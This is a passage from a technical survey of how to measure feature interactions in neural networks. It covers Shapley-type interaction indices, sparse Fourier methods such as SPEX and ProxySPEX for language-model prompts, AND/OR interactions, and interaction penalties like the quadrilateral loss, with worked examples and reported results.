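| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

Archipelago gives each pair a strength of ½, merges the three pairs and reports one set with a contribution of 1.

The scores of the Shapley interaction index can add up to more than the change in the output. For a product of ten features, switching all ten from absent to present changes the output by 1, but the pair scores alone total 5. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize this excess and give a second example, a majority vote of three features that outputs 1 when at least two are present. The four-corner difference for a pair is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. The index averages these to 0, although the vote depends only on combinations of features.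 The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair ⅓.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the Shapley-Taylor index assigns too much to the highest order it reports. They choose the scores whose sums best reproduce v(S) across all masked inputs, using a weighted least-squares fit that must be exact when no feature or every feature is present. For x₁x₂x₃, let each feature have score a and each pair score c. The scores must sum to 1, so 3a + 3c = 1. The fit predicts a when one feature is present and 2a + c when two are, but the true output is 0 in both cases. Both cases have equal weight, so the error is smallest at a = −⅙ and c = ½.

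With the Faith-Shap scores, the prediction is off by ⅙ for each of the six partly masked inputs. With the Shapley-Taylor scores, it is exact when one feature is unmasked but off by ⅓ when two are, which doubles the total squared error. However, Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative score, which is hard to explain because no feature has an effect on its own. Faith-Shap's pair scores match the Shapley interaction index's ½ only because there are three features. For a product of four, Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.3 and the Shapley interaction index gives ⅓.

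Four natural requirements determine the Shapley value uniquely: when functions are added, their scores must add too; interchangeable features must get equal scores; a feature without influence must get zero; and the scores must total the change in output. Many interaction indices meet these requirements. The Shapley interaction index drops the last one and adds a rule that derives larger interactions from smaller ones. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap keep all four, and each adds a different rule. I would not look for one correct index, since the indices differ only in how they treat terms larger than the chosen order. If a model has no such terms, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree.

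### Estimating the scores from a sample

Exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ masked outputs, so in practice analysts use a sample. The estimator in *SHAP-IQ* (2023) reweights the same sampled outputs for every interaction, which makes it fast and applicable to any order. Its estimates are noisy, with variance that grows with the square of the model's output, and more steeply for larger interactions. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a regression instead and is more accurate, but it needs enough samples to estimate many interaction terms.

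*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called ProxySHAP. It trains boosted trees to predict the network's output given which features are present. A masked input reaches a leaf of a tree only if certain features are present and others absent, so each leaf's contribution to an interaction has an exact formula. Adding up the leaves' contributions gives the trees' interactions quickly. The method can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors from the same sample and add them as a correction.

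The correction makes the result exact once the sample includes every subset, but with few samples it can make the estimate worse. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2 among n features, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and the earlier tree-based method ProxySPEX, with both small and large samples.

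Modelling interactions also improves estimates of ordinary Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds chosen interaction terms to the regression that a popular estimator uses. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses ProxySPEX to find important terms and fits only the odd-order ones.

### Shapley values and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect these scores to the additive models of earlier sections. They require that v(S) equal the prediction when all features are present and otherwise depend only on the values of the features in S. Each Möbius term is then a function f_S of those features alone, and the terms add up to the network:

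f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over all subsets S.

They call this sum the Shapley-GAM. It has the form of a generalized additive model but may contain interactions of every order. A feature's Shapley value is its own curve plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

So a Shapley value alone can't show whether a feature acts separately or through interactions. A feature can even score zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. Conversely, every way of dividing a function into such terms corresponds to some way of masking. The freedom to move effects between curves and pair terms, which purification removes, is therefore the same as the freedom to choose v.

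Bordt and von Luxburg also define n-Shapley values, which include interactions of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d they are the terms of the Shapley-GAM. If the function has no interactions of more than n features, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover its terms exactly. This requires that the features be independent or that the analyst replace masked features with values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features.

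For a NAM, this means the Shapley values are the heights of its centred curves, even when features are correlated. Masking feature i replaces fᵢ(xᵢ) with the mean of fᵢ, so unmasking it changes the sum by the difference between the two, whatever else is masked. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model trained on United States census data, and the values from a standard program for approximating Shapley values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

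For a network with interactions, Di Cecco uses the same decomposition to derive a summary that takes less computation. The method swaps one feature between the input x and a random case from the data, then computes the four-corner difference with all the other features as the second argument. The average of this difference over many random cases equals the sum of all Shapley-GAM interaction terms that contain the feature. This takes only a few evaluations per feature and random case, but it doesn't identify which other features the feature interacts with, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

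### Tests against known interactions

Friedman and Popescu tested the H-statistic on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, of which 92 were irrelevant. The true function contained one interaction among three features and one between two others. Their model was a collection of rules taken from decision trees. The statistic identified the five interacting features, showed no evidence of interaction for the other relevant features, and correctly detected the three-way interaction. The test used an accurate model, since allowing interactions had reduced the error in estimating the true function from 0.43 to 0.18.

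Janizek and colleagues trained small networks with smooth activation functions on two sums, each made of ten pairwise terms among five features. One sum used products and the other used minimums and maximums. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the true interactions, averaged over the data ("overall") or for individual inputs.

| Method | Products, overall | Products, per input | Min/max, overall | Min/max, per input |
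|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID (from weights) | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |

Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index were practically tied, as they were in a second test, where the researchers added noise to the highest-ranked interactions and retrained the network. All the methods did poorly at explaining individual inputs when the interactions were minimums or maximums. This may be partly because the comparison counted the whole value of a term such as max(x₁, x₂) as interaction, although the term also contains main effects.

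Tsang and colleagues tested functions with 40 features and much larger interactions. On a function made of products, almost every method ranked the pairs perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Another function contained two terms that each switched on only when 20 particular features all had their actual values. ArchDetect, Archipelago's detector, still had an AUC of 1, while the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor scored 0.50 and NID scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

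This result reflects the estimation more than the indices themselves. Each term jumps from −1 to 1, so the exact Shapley interaction index would give every pair within a term at least 2/19 and every other pair 0, which would rank the pairs perfectly. The sampled version evidently missed the rare subsets that matter. The test suited ArchDetect well because ArchDetect always checks the context in which all features are present.

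In a separate test, Tsang and colleagues compared contributions with human labels, using the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores. For phrases in film reviews, Archipelago's contributions had a correlation of 0.84 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for Integrated Gradients and 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor. For parts of photographs, the AUCs were 0.92, 0.79 and 0.63. The labels recorded what the phrases and objects meant, not whether their parts interacted, so a pure interaction score was unlikely to do well. Archipelago is still used for comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for interacting sets in image classifiers.

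High-order interactions are hard to measure even when the analyst can evaluate every subset of features. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard pattern in three or seven dimensions, replacing masked features with up to a million random samples. They recovered the three-way interaction precisely. They could detect the seven-way interaction but not measure it accurately, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

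### The scores depend on the masking

The main objection to all these scores is that they depend on what replaces a masked feature. The next table gives the Möbius terms for the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1,1), under five kinds of masking. In the last two rows, the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), equally often, so the features are perfectly correlated.

| Masked features take | Starting value | Each feature | Pair |
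|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The baseline (½,½) | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Random values, all four corners equally common | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Random values, correlated data | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Values that fit the remaining feature, correlated data | ½ | ½ | −½ |

Every row adds up to the output of 1, but the interaction ranges from −½ to 1. The second row may be the most worrying in practice, because analysts often use the average of each feature as the baseline. The average of the four corners is (½,½), and with that baseline none of the four evaluations falls below the kink, so the interaction disappears. The H-statistic also falls from ⅓ to 0 on the correlated data, because two separate curves fit the two existing points perfectly.

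The type of interaction measured also depends on which state counts as absent. The unit switches on only when both features change from (0,0), but it switches off when either changes from (1,1), so an AND becomes an OR. Chen, Lou and colleagues therefore describe networks with both AND and OR interactions, but an output can be divided between them in many ways. When they searched twice for the simplest division in the same language model, from different starting points, only 21% of the top 100 interactions matched. To address this, they look for interactions shared by several networks trained on the same task.

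Correlated features strengthen the objection, because masking can create inputs that do not exist. In the California data, combining San Diego's latitude with San Francisco's longitude gives a point in the Pacific. No training data constrained the network's prediction there, but the four-corner difference still includes it. Drawing replacement values from the data does not prevent this, because the combination may be unrealistic even when each value is realistic. Di Cecco's summary has the same problem at the two corners that mix features from different cases.

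An analyst can avoid impossible inputs by drawing replacements only from cases that match the remaining features, as in the last row of the table. But correlation between features can then appear as interaction. For example, the function f = x₁ ignores x₂. On the correlated data, though, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets a term of ½ and the pair a term of −½. Bordt and von Luxburg show that such masking recovers additive models only if the features are independent. They consider this a statistical argument for ignoring the correlation when drawing replacements.

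I find that argument convincing for questions about how a network computes its output, since a score should not report interactions in a function of one feature. I find it less convincing for questions about how the network behaves on realistic cases, because an interaction that appears only at locations in the Pacific doesn't affect the predicted price of any house.

Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines from the training data when no single one is natural. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but the average can hide opposite results from different baselines. A specific baseline may be more useful for a specific decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want a comparison with a typical successful applicant. Reporting the scores for several baselines would at least show how much the scores vary.

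Correlation can also cause the network itself to learn interactions that don't exist in the world, which better masking can't solve. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in the training data, a model can fit the curve x₁² just as well with the product x₁x₂. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and discourage them in tree models by rewarding repeated splits on the same feature, but this has no direct equivalent in a dense network.

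Di Cecco found a related instability in networks trained with a penalty on interactions, which a later section describes. Across four datasets and five random starting points, the size of a feature's interactions before the penalty took effect barely predicted which ones the network kept. A network may therefore be able to lose a high-scoring interaction with little effect on its accuracy.

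## Finding interactions among words in language models

The scores in the previous section use a network's outputs on masked inputs, but a long prompt has far too many maskings to try. Each word can be kept or replaced with a placeholder, so a prompt of n words has 2ⁿ maskings, and each requires running the model. A 20-word prompt has about a million maskings, and a 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰. Even listing the groups of words that might interact takes a lot of work, since 100 words form about 75 million groups of five.

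In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present an interaction method that can handle about 1,000 features. They say earlier methods can handle only about 20. Like those methods, SPEX needs the model's output to be a single number. For a classifier, this number is the score of one class before conversion to a probability. For a model that writes text, it measures how likely the model is to give its original answer when some words of the prompt are missing.

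### A three-word Fourier transform

SPEX rewrites the output as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set of words. The coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S),

where f(S) is the output when the masking keeps only the words in S, and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ maskings. An output gets a plus sign if the masking keeps an even number of the words in T, and a minus sign otherwise.

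Consider a made-up sentiment score for three words. "Brilliant" always adds 1. "Never" or "fails" alone subtracts 2, but together they add 2.

| Words kept | Output | Sign for {never} | Sign for {never, fails} | Sign for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | + | + | + |
| never | −2 | − | − | − |
| fails | −2 | + | − | − |
| brilliant | 1 | + | + | − |
| never, fails | 2 | − | + | + |
| never, brilliant | −1 | − | − | + |
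| fails, brilliant | −1 | + | − | + |
| all three | 3 | − | + | − |

Adding the outputs with the signs for {never, fails} gives 12, so this pair's coefficient is 12/8 = 1.5. Each single word has a coefficient of −0.5, and the other four coefficients are zero. Adding the coefficients with the signs in a row gives that row's output. For the row with all three words, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.

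A single word's coefficient is minus half its average effect. "Never" subtracts 2 without "fails" and adds 4 with it, so its average effect is +1. A word-by-word explanation would therefore give all three words the same positive score, although only "brilliant" is positive by itself. Kang and colleagues describe the same mistake in "Her acting never fails to impress", where such methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average four-corner difference, which is 6 for "never" and "fails".

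The Möbius transform describes the same outputs just as completely, but it amplifies noise. In their work on AND and OR interactions, Chen and colleagues show that the variance of random noise in the outputs is multiplied by 2ᵏ in the Möbius term for k words, or by 1,024 for ten words. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the maskings, so small errors stay small. SPEX therefore searches for Fourier coefficients and converts them into other scores afterwards.

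### Recovering the large coefficients from fewer runs

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets of words. If an analyst runs only four maskings in the example, keeping no words, only "never", only "fails" and "brilliant", or all three words, the outputs are 0, −2, −1 and 3. A Fourier transform that treats "fails" and "brilliant" as one unit turns these outputs into 0, −0.5, −1 and 1.5. Each of these numbers is the sum of two of the original eight coefficients. The last, 1.5, is the sum of the coefficients for {never, fails} and {never, brilliant}.

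To separate them, the analyst flips "brilliant" in all four maskings, restoring it where it was masked and masking it where it was present. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains "brilliant". The 1.5 stays the same, so it belongs to {never, fails}. The −1 becomes 0, so it combined two nonzero coefficients, one for "fails" and one for "brilliant".

With three words, this takes all eight possible runs, but with hundreds of words it takes far fewer than all the possible runs. SPEX typically uses three groups of maskings, each of which divides the coefficients among 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient, and the way its sign changes under different flips identifies its set of words. Kang and colleagues choose the flips with an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing damaged digital messages. This lets SPEX identify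 sets of up to about five words, with some tolerance for wrong signs in smaller sets. SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums that contain it, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum.

At this setting, SPEX takes 21,504 runs for prompts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for prompts of 974 to 1,992 words. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length. For prompts of 14 words or fewer, trying every masking takes fewer runs than SPEX.

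### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues measured an explanation's faithfulness, the share of the variation in a model's output across random maskings that the explanation predicts. In the three-word example, an additive explanation has a faithfulness of 0.25, because the pair accounts for the other three quarters of the variation.

The experiments used DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B on two question-answering datasets. HotpotQA requires information from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting or sorting. The features were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that score each feature separately, and with a method that fits all pairs of features.

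| Data | Features in the input | SPEX | Separate scores | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On short inputs, pairs of words captured most of what SPEX captured. On the longest inputs, where fitting all pairs was impractical, SPEX still beat scoring each word separately, but by a smaller margin. Shapley values often did worse than predicting the average output every time, since they only have to add up correctly for the unmasked prompt.

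SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. Faithfulness also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71, so the small number for the longest reviews probably reflects both what SPEX could recover and how few interactions the classifier had.

SPEX can also help find the cause of an error. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. There was then no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, those two plus "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms hardly helped, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors.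 This is useful evidence because the changed prompts were ordinary text without placeholders. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would be a good further test, since those two words might have caused the errors without "trolley".

### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from trees

For many models, tens of thousands of runs take too much computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) match the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. They use the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, they took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

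This resembles heredity, but the definition of an interaction does not guarantee it. Suppose an output is 1 when an odd number of three words are present and 0 otherwise. Every pair interacts, but each pair's four-corner difference averages to zero over the presence and absence of the third word, so only the triple and the constant have nonzero coefficients.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random maskings and, like ProxySHAP in the previous section, trains boosted trees on the results. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. In the earlier example, one tree could split on "never" and then on "fails". The outputs are 0 and −2 without "never", and −2 and 2 with it. Half the difference between the outputs is 1 in the first case and −2 in the second. The coefficient of "fails" is the average of these two values, −0.5, and the coefficient of the pair is half their difference,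 1.5.

Each split in a tree is chosen for its immediate benefit, so trees find a large group of interacting features more easily if smaller groups within it also matter. They did poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five features each and no smaller interactions.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, on HotpotQA, and on images with captions. For 256 words, they used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs. The explanations were on average 15% to 25% more faithful than those from a regression that gave each feature its own score. About 200 coefficients were enough for the reviews and captions. Total time fell about threefold for reviews and fivefold for captioned images, a smaller reduction than in the number of runs.

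Thies and colleagues object that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions rather than the model's. They also point out that its calculation can take time proportional to 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, so it has to discard terms. Their own method, ProxySHAP, can use deeper trees, but its correction for the trees' errors helps less when there are many features. For long prompts, the trees' interactions may therefore still be the best available estimate.

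SPEX also works on models for tabular data. Jia and colleagues used it to choose interactions for additive models, with up to 500 maskings per row. With 200 maskings, 82% of the eight selected interactions were the same as with 500.

### Interactions among attention heads

The same methods apply to parts of a network if the analyst switches off components instead of masking words. Each attention layer in a language model contains several heads that work in parallel. Butler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, one subset at a time, and measured the model's accuracy for each.

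In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly separately. Interactions were stronger in later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer. When the researchers used these results to decide which heads to remove, the smaller model was more accurate than when they scored each head separately. The test had only 111 questions, so each answer changed the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead treat interactions between attention heads as noise. They also switch off random subsets of heads, but fit only an individual effect for each one. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, removing as few as five heads lowered performance on tasks such as mathematics by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. The method needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations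 than testing heads one by one.

These results are compatible because an additive approximation can identify a few heads with large individual effects without predicting what happens when many heads are removed. Bair and colleagues found that a model performed poorly when they kept the important heads and removed most of the others. Researchers therefore have more reason to measure interactions when they want to remove many heads.

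### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes a model's outputs on masked inputs using two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction contributes when all of its words are present, and its size is the Möbius term. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its words is present. For example, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to make a review negative. The size of an OR interaction is calculated by swapping kept and masked words in the Möbius formula and reversing the sign.

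Using both AND and OR interactions can shorten a description. In the three-word example, using only AND interactions requires −2 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +6 for the pair. One OR interaction of −2 and one AND interaction of +4 give the same outputs and reduce the total absolute size from 10 to 6.

To choose between such descriptions, Chen and colleagues divide the output for each masking into

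v_and = ½v + γ and v_or = ½v − γ.

They adjust a separate γ for every masking to minimize the total absolute size of all the interactions. This requires all 2ⁿ outputs, so the method, unlike SPEX, suits only a small number of words or image patches.

When all the terms are included, the interactions reproduce the output of any function on every masking, a property the group emphasizes. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) explains that the signs in the Möbius formula are the only ones that ensure this. The group's stronger claim is that a small number of terms is enough to match the outputs closely. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) is its main theoretical argument for that claim. The paper removes small noise from the outputs before counting the important interactions in real networks.

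Lou, Yan and colleagues report in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) that a prompt usually yields 50 to 150 interactions, although even ten words could form about 2,000. In one of their examples, the AND interaction between "strong" and "spatial" adds 0.87 to the log-odds that the next word is "variation".

### Do different models share interactions?

Lou and colleagues compared 15 open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on financial and general text. They counted an interaction as shared by two models if it involved the same words and had the same sign in both. Shared interactions tended to involve fewer words, and more advanced models shared more of them. The effects of unshared interactions mostly cancelled each other out, so the shared ones accounted for most of the prediction score. The researchers suggest that advanced models may be converging on common patterns of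 inference, but say the cause is still an open question.

Chen and colleagues earlier found shared interactions between two sizes of BERT and between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. However, their method favors shared interactions. It fits the AND and OR parts of both models together and mainly penalizes the larger of the two models' interactions for each set of words, so an interaction that one model already has adds little to the penalty when the other has it too. Lou and colleagues follow this earlier work in learning the interactions, so the extraction method may account for some of the agreement they found.

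Noise in the outputs for masked prompts could also produce part of the pattern. It affects interactions among large groups of words most, so these would match less often between models even if the models worked in the same way. Noise would also make these interactions cancel. All the interactions have to add up to the change in output between the fully masked and the unmasked prompt, so an error in the output for a partly masked prompt can't alter their total and must create positive and negative interactions that offset each other exactly. Lou and colleagues also compare the unshared interactions to noise, but they suspect patterns that a single model has overfitted, which would look much the same as errors in the masked outputs.

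### Computation or a description of masking?

Researchers disagree about how much a short list of interactions reveals about a network. Lou and colleagues treat the interactions as "primitive inference patterns" that the model uses. They argue that the patterns are few, often make sense to people, and match the model's output on every masking of the input. Chen and colleagues, from the same group, are more cautious, writing that this matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. They extracted two largely different lists from the same model, as described in the previous section. Both lists matched the same outputs, so the match can't show which list the network uses, if it uses either.

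The number of interactions in a function also depends on the terms used to describe it. A logical OR of ten words can be written as one OR interaction, but it takes 1,023 AND interactions. A logical AND of ten words is one AND interaction, but it has 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients. A short list of interactions therefore partly reflects a good choice of terms. In reply, the group looks for interactions that several models share, which makes an accidental pattern less likely. However, two networks can respond to masking in the same way and still compute their outputs differently.

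Butler and colleagues make a more limited claim. They say that ProxySPEX can be used to answer "what combinations of inputs matter?" and that other methods are then needed to explain how the model computes with them. The evidence supports this claim better. High faithfulness shows that an explanation predicts the effects of masking, which is already useful for finding errors. But prompts full of placeholders are unlike ordinary text, and the results depend on the choice of placeholder, as with any baseline. Rewriting a prompt with synonyms, as in the trolley example, tests whether an interaction also matters in normal text. To show that the network computes the interaction as a unit, researchers would need to find the components responsible and check that altering them changes it.

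## Making additivity adjustable: interaction penalties and gated experts

Di Cecco adds the square of the four-corner difference to a dense network's training loss to weaken the network's interactions. Increasing the weight on this penalty moves the network from unrestricted to nearly additive. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) presents a different design with similarly adjustable additivity, in which each feature has several possible curves and the other features determine how to mix them.

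### The quadrilateral loss

Take two cases from the data, x and x̃, and a feature i. Let x⁽ⁱ⁾ be x with the value of feature i from x̃, and let x̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be x̃ with the value of feature i from x. Di Cecco's quadrilateral residual is

Qᵢ(x, x̃) = f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + f(x̃).

This is the four-corner difference between feature i and all the other features taken together. For example, suppose f = x₁x₂ + x₃ and the two cases are (1, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 2).

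| Swapped feature | f(x) | f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) | f(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) | f(x̃) | Qᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃ | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Training minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the average of Qᵢ² over features and pairs of cases. Each training step estimates this average from random pairs of cases and only four of the features, but training still takes about three times as long as without the penalty.

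The proof that only additive functions have zero residual everywhere uses a fixed reference input c. If Qᵢ(x, c) = 0, then replacing feature i of x with its reference value lowers the output by f(c with xᵢ) − f(c), which depends only on xᵢ. Replacing the features one after another turns x into c, so f(x) equals f(c) plus one such term for each feature. The intermediate inputs mix values from x and c, so the proof requires these mixtures to be possible inputs too.

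Like any four-corner difference, the residual can detect the kinks of a ReLU network, which mixed second derivatives miss. An earlier penalty partly solved this problem too. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, trained image generators so that each input would control one property of the picture, such as an object's colour, independently of the others. They penalize the squared mixed derivatives but estimate them from finite differences. For a random vector v of 1s and −1s, they compute

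[G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)]/ε²

and take the variance over several such vectors, which is proportional to the sum of the squared mixed derivatives. With ε = 0.1, this works for ReLU networks but detects only kinks close to z. Di Cecco does not compare the two penalties. The networks in Di Cecco's experiments also use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the advantage for ReLU networks follows from the formula but has not yet had a direct test.

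### Removing interactions from a house-price model

Di Cecco trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on the California data, using nine values of λ and three random starting points for each. The table includes five of the nine λ values. Its third column shows the typical size of a four-corner difference in dollars, calculated by taking the square root of the second column and converting it.

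| λ | Average Q² | Typical size of Q | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | $92,000 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | $27,000 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | $11,000 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | $3,200 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | $1,000 | 0.470 |

At λ = 0.1, 91% of the measured interaction disappeared while the error rose by only 2%. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions were redundant and that a network without them is close to the original. But the 91% is the drop in squared four-corner differences. The typical difference fell by 71%, to $27,000, which is still large for a house price.

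The small network also gained little from its interactions. Without a penalty, its error was 0.370, barely below the 0.376 that Di Cecco's best exactly additive network reached with two hidden layers. An unrestricted network with two hidden layers had an error of 0.282. Setting λ to 1 removed about 98% of its interaction and raised its error by 16%, to 0.328, compared with an 8% increase for the small network. Removing interactions therefore seems to raise error more in a network that gains more from them.

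Two of the four corners mix the features of two districts, so some of the interaction that can be removed with little increase in test error may also lie at impossible inputs, such as houses with more bedrooms than rooms. Removing interaction there does not affect the test error. For the same reason, the penalty does not guarantee additivity far from the data, as Di Cecco acknowledges.

Even the strongest penalties left an average Q² of about 0.0001. Di Cecco attributes this to noise in the estimate, but an additive network would score exactly zero on every pair of cases, so the remainder must be a tiny amount of real interaction that training did not remove.

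### When fewer interactions reduce the error

The penalty can improve accuracy on small datasets. Di Cecco used measurements of 1,599 red wines to predict their quality ratings. The error fell from 0.480 without a penalty to 0.454 at λ = 3, and every λ from 0.3 to 3 reduced the error in all ten runs. The interactions had evidently fitted noise. In a test on the strength of concrete, the gain looked substantial after three runs, but after ten it was marginal and appeared only at the smallest penalty.

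The gains were larger on two medical datasets. With λ = 1, the AUC rose from 0.812 to 0.838 for diabetes (768 patients) and from 0.895 to 0.924 for heart disease (303 patients). The penalty, applied here to the log-odds, removed 99.7% of the interaction on that scale. Exactly additive models did about equally well. With so few patients, a dense network is unlikely to distinguish real interactions from accidental ones.

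Ordinary training methods might produce part of this gain. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) shows that dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, weakens interactions more than main effects. If dropout removes each feature with probability p, all k features of an interaction remain with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, a main effect shrinks to one half and a product of four features to one sixteenth. In a text-classification task with an added class that depended on k new features, the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3. Weight decay and early stopping did not target interactions in this way. Di Cecco does not compare the quadrilateral loss with dropout, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on small datasets requires the new penalty.

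In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) penalize interactions according to how much of the input must be visible for them to appear. They compare a network's output on a small random set of image patches with its output on a larger set. If the larger set has twice as many patches, they subtract twice the smaller set's output from the larger set's, which cancels the main effects. They then train the network either to classify images from this difference or to make the difference uninformative. Networks that relied on interactions in small contexts generalized better and were more resistant to adversarial changes, but fitted the training data less well. This agrees with the results on small tables, although these experiments used a different kind of restriction.

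λ has no units, because Q² and the squared error are both in squared units of the outcome. Di Cecco suggests starting near the ratio of error to interaction in an unpenalized network, which ranged from 0.18 to 4.4 on six datasets, or simply using λ = 1. Choosing λ for accuracy alone can defeat the purpose. On the California data, an automatic search selected a λ of about 0.06 and reduced the error to 0.301, mostly by letting the interactions back in. It makes more sense to decide first how much interaction is acceptable.

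### Which interactions remain

Di Cecco also records each feature's average Q² during training. The network first trains for 15 rounds without the penalty, and then λ rises gradually. In one run on the California data, longitude's interaction fell from 0.870 to 0.0006 and latitude's from 0.899 to 0.0007. Average occupancy started much lower, at 0.011, but ended at 0.0019, the highest of all the features.

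Across 20 runs, five on each of four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's interaction before the penalty and at the end averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. The first run on each dataset had suggested no relationship, but Di Cecco corrected this after repeating the experiment. Di Cecco concludes that interaction scores from a finished network are a poor guide to which pairs a GA2M should include.

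That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. In the California run, the penalty removed 99.8% of the total interaction, so the final ranking is based on tiny remainders. A modeller who used it to choose pairs would start with occupancy, although in other experiments the most useful pair for predicting prices was latitude and longitude. Occupancy also has a few extreme values, and a swap involving one can produce a large Q. A more direct test would allow one pair at a time to interact and measure how much the error falls.

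The penalty has a clearer use in checking plots. People often plot a network's output against one feature while holding the others at their averages. If the network has interactions, the curve's shape depends on the values chosen for the other features. Di Cecco found that the curves for income and house age hardly changed with λ, so they were trustworthy even without a penalty. The curves for latitude and longitude kept changing until λ reached about 10. Drawing each curve for several settings of the other features would also reveal this dependence in an existing network without retraining, though Di Cecco has not tried this.

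### Routes to exact additivity

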